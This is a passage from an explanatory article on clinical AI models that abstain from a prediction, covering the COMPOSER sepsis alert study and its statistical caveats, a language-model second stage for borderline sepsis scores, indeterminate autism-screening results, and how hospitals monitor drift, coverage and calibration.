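In December 2022 the university turned on COMPOSER in two of its emergency departments. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score was above the threshold, an alert appeared with the main reasons for it. The nurse could reply that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Nurses chose the last option for about 55% of alerts and dismissed only 5.9% without answering.

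*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before the model's launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it.

| | Before | After | Expected without COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 9.5% | 11.4% (9.8–13.0) |
| Received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 53.4% | 48.4% (45.5–51.0) |

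The researchers' headline figure, a fall in the death rate of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives saved, comes from comparing the last two columns. The raw fall was only 0.8 points, about 9 deaths, and could easily be due to chance. The other 13 lives depend on a statistical model's estimate that deaths would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible, because the second period ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes are worse in winter. But the model was fitted to data from only one whole winter and part of another, both during the COVID-19 pandemic.

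The definition of sepsis could also have made the result look better than it was. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a blood culture and given at least four days of antibiotics. If alerts prompted doctors to do this for milder infections, the count would include more patients who were likely to survive, and the death rate would fall even if no lives were saved. The number of sepsis patients did rise from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, or about 110 extra patients over the period. If none of them died, the death rate among the rest was 10.5%, no better than before. However, Boussina and colleagues found no difference in average severity between the two periods, which counts against this explanation, and a busy winter could have produced the extra patients.

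Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that patients at the other had more underlying illness and that prompt treatment therefore helped them less. They also warn that staff may have followed the alerts because they knew someone was watching. The launch included training sessions, which might have improved sepsis care regardless of the alert. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that a study without randomisation can't prove cause and effect, and that they didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as from unnecessary antibiotics.

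Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the study doesn't test how clinicians respond to abstention. Neither an indeterminate result nor a low-risk result triggered an alert, so the nurse saw the same thing in both cases.

### Passing doubtful cases to a second model

A later version of COMPOSER gives some doubtful cases to a language model before involving staff. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), the system raised an alarm directly when COMPOSER's score was above 0.75. For scores from 0.5 to 0.75, Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, searched the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of illnesses that resemble it. A separate calculation used those signs to rank possible diagnoses, and the system raised an alarm only if severe sepsis was among the top five and the notes suggested a bacterial infection.

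In 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024, this raised the positive predictive value from 25.1% to 58.2% and left sensitivity at 70.8%. False alarms fell by about three quarters. The developers had chosen the range of scores using earlier patients, so the test of accuracy was fair, but it didn't measure whether patients did better. The system also deals with a different kind of doubt from the one that makes COMPOSER abstain, because it re-examines familiar patients whose scores are near the threshold.

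### How doctors handled indeterminate autism results

In the study by Sohl and colleagues, seven primary-care doctors could see when the model abstained. They belonged to ECHO Autism, a programme that trains community doctors to diagnose autism themselves. Canvas Dx gave an indeterminate result for 38 of their 80 patients. Using their own observations, the child's history and the standard diagnostic criteria, the doctors diagnosed autism in 8 of the 38 (21%) and ruled it out in the other 30.

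The doctors may have been right about all of them, but no independent specialist checked. Given the respiratory failure study, the doctors may sometimes have taken "indeterminate" to mean "probably not". Among the first 254 Canvas Dx prescriptions, where autism was about as common as in the ECHO study, specialists diagnosed it in 28 of the 94 children with indeterminate results (30%). The ECHO study had only 38 children, so the difference in diagnosis rates could easily be due to chance.

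Four of the seven doctors were unlikely to recommend the device in place of further direct observation when the result was indeterminate. Three said it saved time overall, two disagreed and two were unsure.

A rough calculation shows why they might disagree. The doctor's part of Canvas Dx took 6 minutes 20 seconds on average, and the observation test it replaced took about 20 minutes. If 47.5% of children get an indeterminate result and all of them also need the old test, the average is 6.3 + 0.475 × 20 = 15.8 minutes per child, a saving of about a fifth. At the original trial's abstention rate of 68%, the saving disappears.

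Families waited an average of 39 days for a diagnosis, compared with published waits of 180 to 264 days at nearby specialist centres. Most of that difference probably comes from having primary care doctors who were already trained to diagnose autism before they had the device. The study had no comparison group without the device.

### What to monitor

The San Diego team set up checks for distribution shift. A dashboard tracks the median of every input and shows when one leaves its normal range, which can reveal a faulty data feed before any patient outcomes are known. Every two weeks the team also measures sensitivity and positive predictive value, and a plan agreed in advance triggers retraining if either falls too far. The model had not needed retraining when Boussina and colleagues published.

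Two weeks of data give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. At about 8 sepsis patients a day, each check would include roughly 110, which gives a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points at a sensitivity of 80%. A fall to 73% would often be hard to distinguish from chance, so the team also needs to pool the results over several months.

There is some sign of a fall that size. The team set COMPOSER's threshold for 80% sensitivity, but the 2025 study measured 72.9% in late 2023 and 70.8% in mid-2024. Over the same period, positive predictive value rose from an expected 20% to 23% and then 25%. A stricter threshold would produce both changes even if the model had not declined, and differences in how the studies selected patients might too. A hospital should therefore record every threshold change alongside the model's results.

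Coverage is quicker to check because it doesn't depend on outcomes. Shashikumar and colleagues propose using the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate results as a trigger for updating the model. If a hospital sees 500 patients a week and the model usually abstains on 15%, the rate will rarely exceed 20% by chance. But coverage can stay steady while accuracy falls sharply, as it did in the pancreatic cancer study, so it can't replace checks on outcomes.

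Those checks need both answered and deferred cases. Doctors will investigate the deferred cases anyway, and comparing their findings with the predictions the model withheld shows whether the threshold is too strict. The answered cases are harder to check, because nobody may look again at a patient labelled "not ill". Fully investigating even a small random sample of them avoids the bias of checking only patients someone already suspected.

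The hospital can use the same sample to check calibration. If 200 labels have an average confidence of 90%, about 20 should be wrong, and more than 32 errors would be strong evidence that the scores have become too high. The hospital should repeat the count for each label and for the main patient groups, since scores that are too high in one group and too low in another can cancel out in the total.

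It should also compare clinicians' decisions on deferred cases with their decisions on similar cases from before the launch. COMPOSER ran for a time in a "silent mode", in which physicians reviewed its output before nurses received any alerts. A trial period like that can supply the earlier cases, if the treating staff can't see the output. Without this comparison, a rise in missed treatments like the one Jabbour and colleagues measured would be hard to notice, because the model's accuracy would look fine.

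Clinicians have to review the cases on which the model abstains. If a clinic sees 200 patients a day, the model abstains on 20% of them, and each abstention takes a clinician 10 minutes, the reviews take almost 7 hours a day. If the model abstains on 30%, they take 10 hours. If the clinic hasn't planned for this extra time, its staff will rush through the cases where the model's confidence was lowest.
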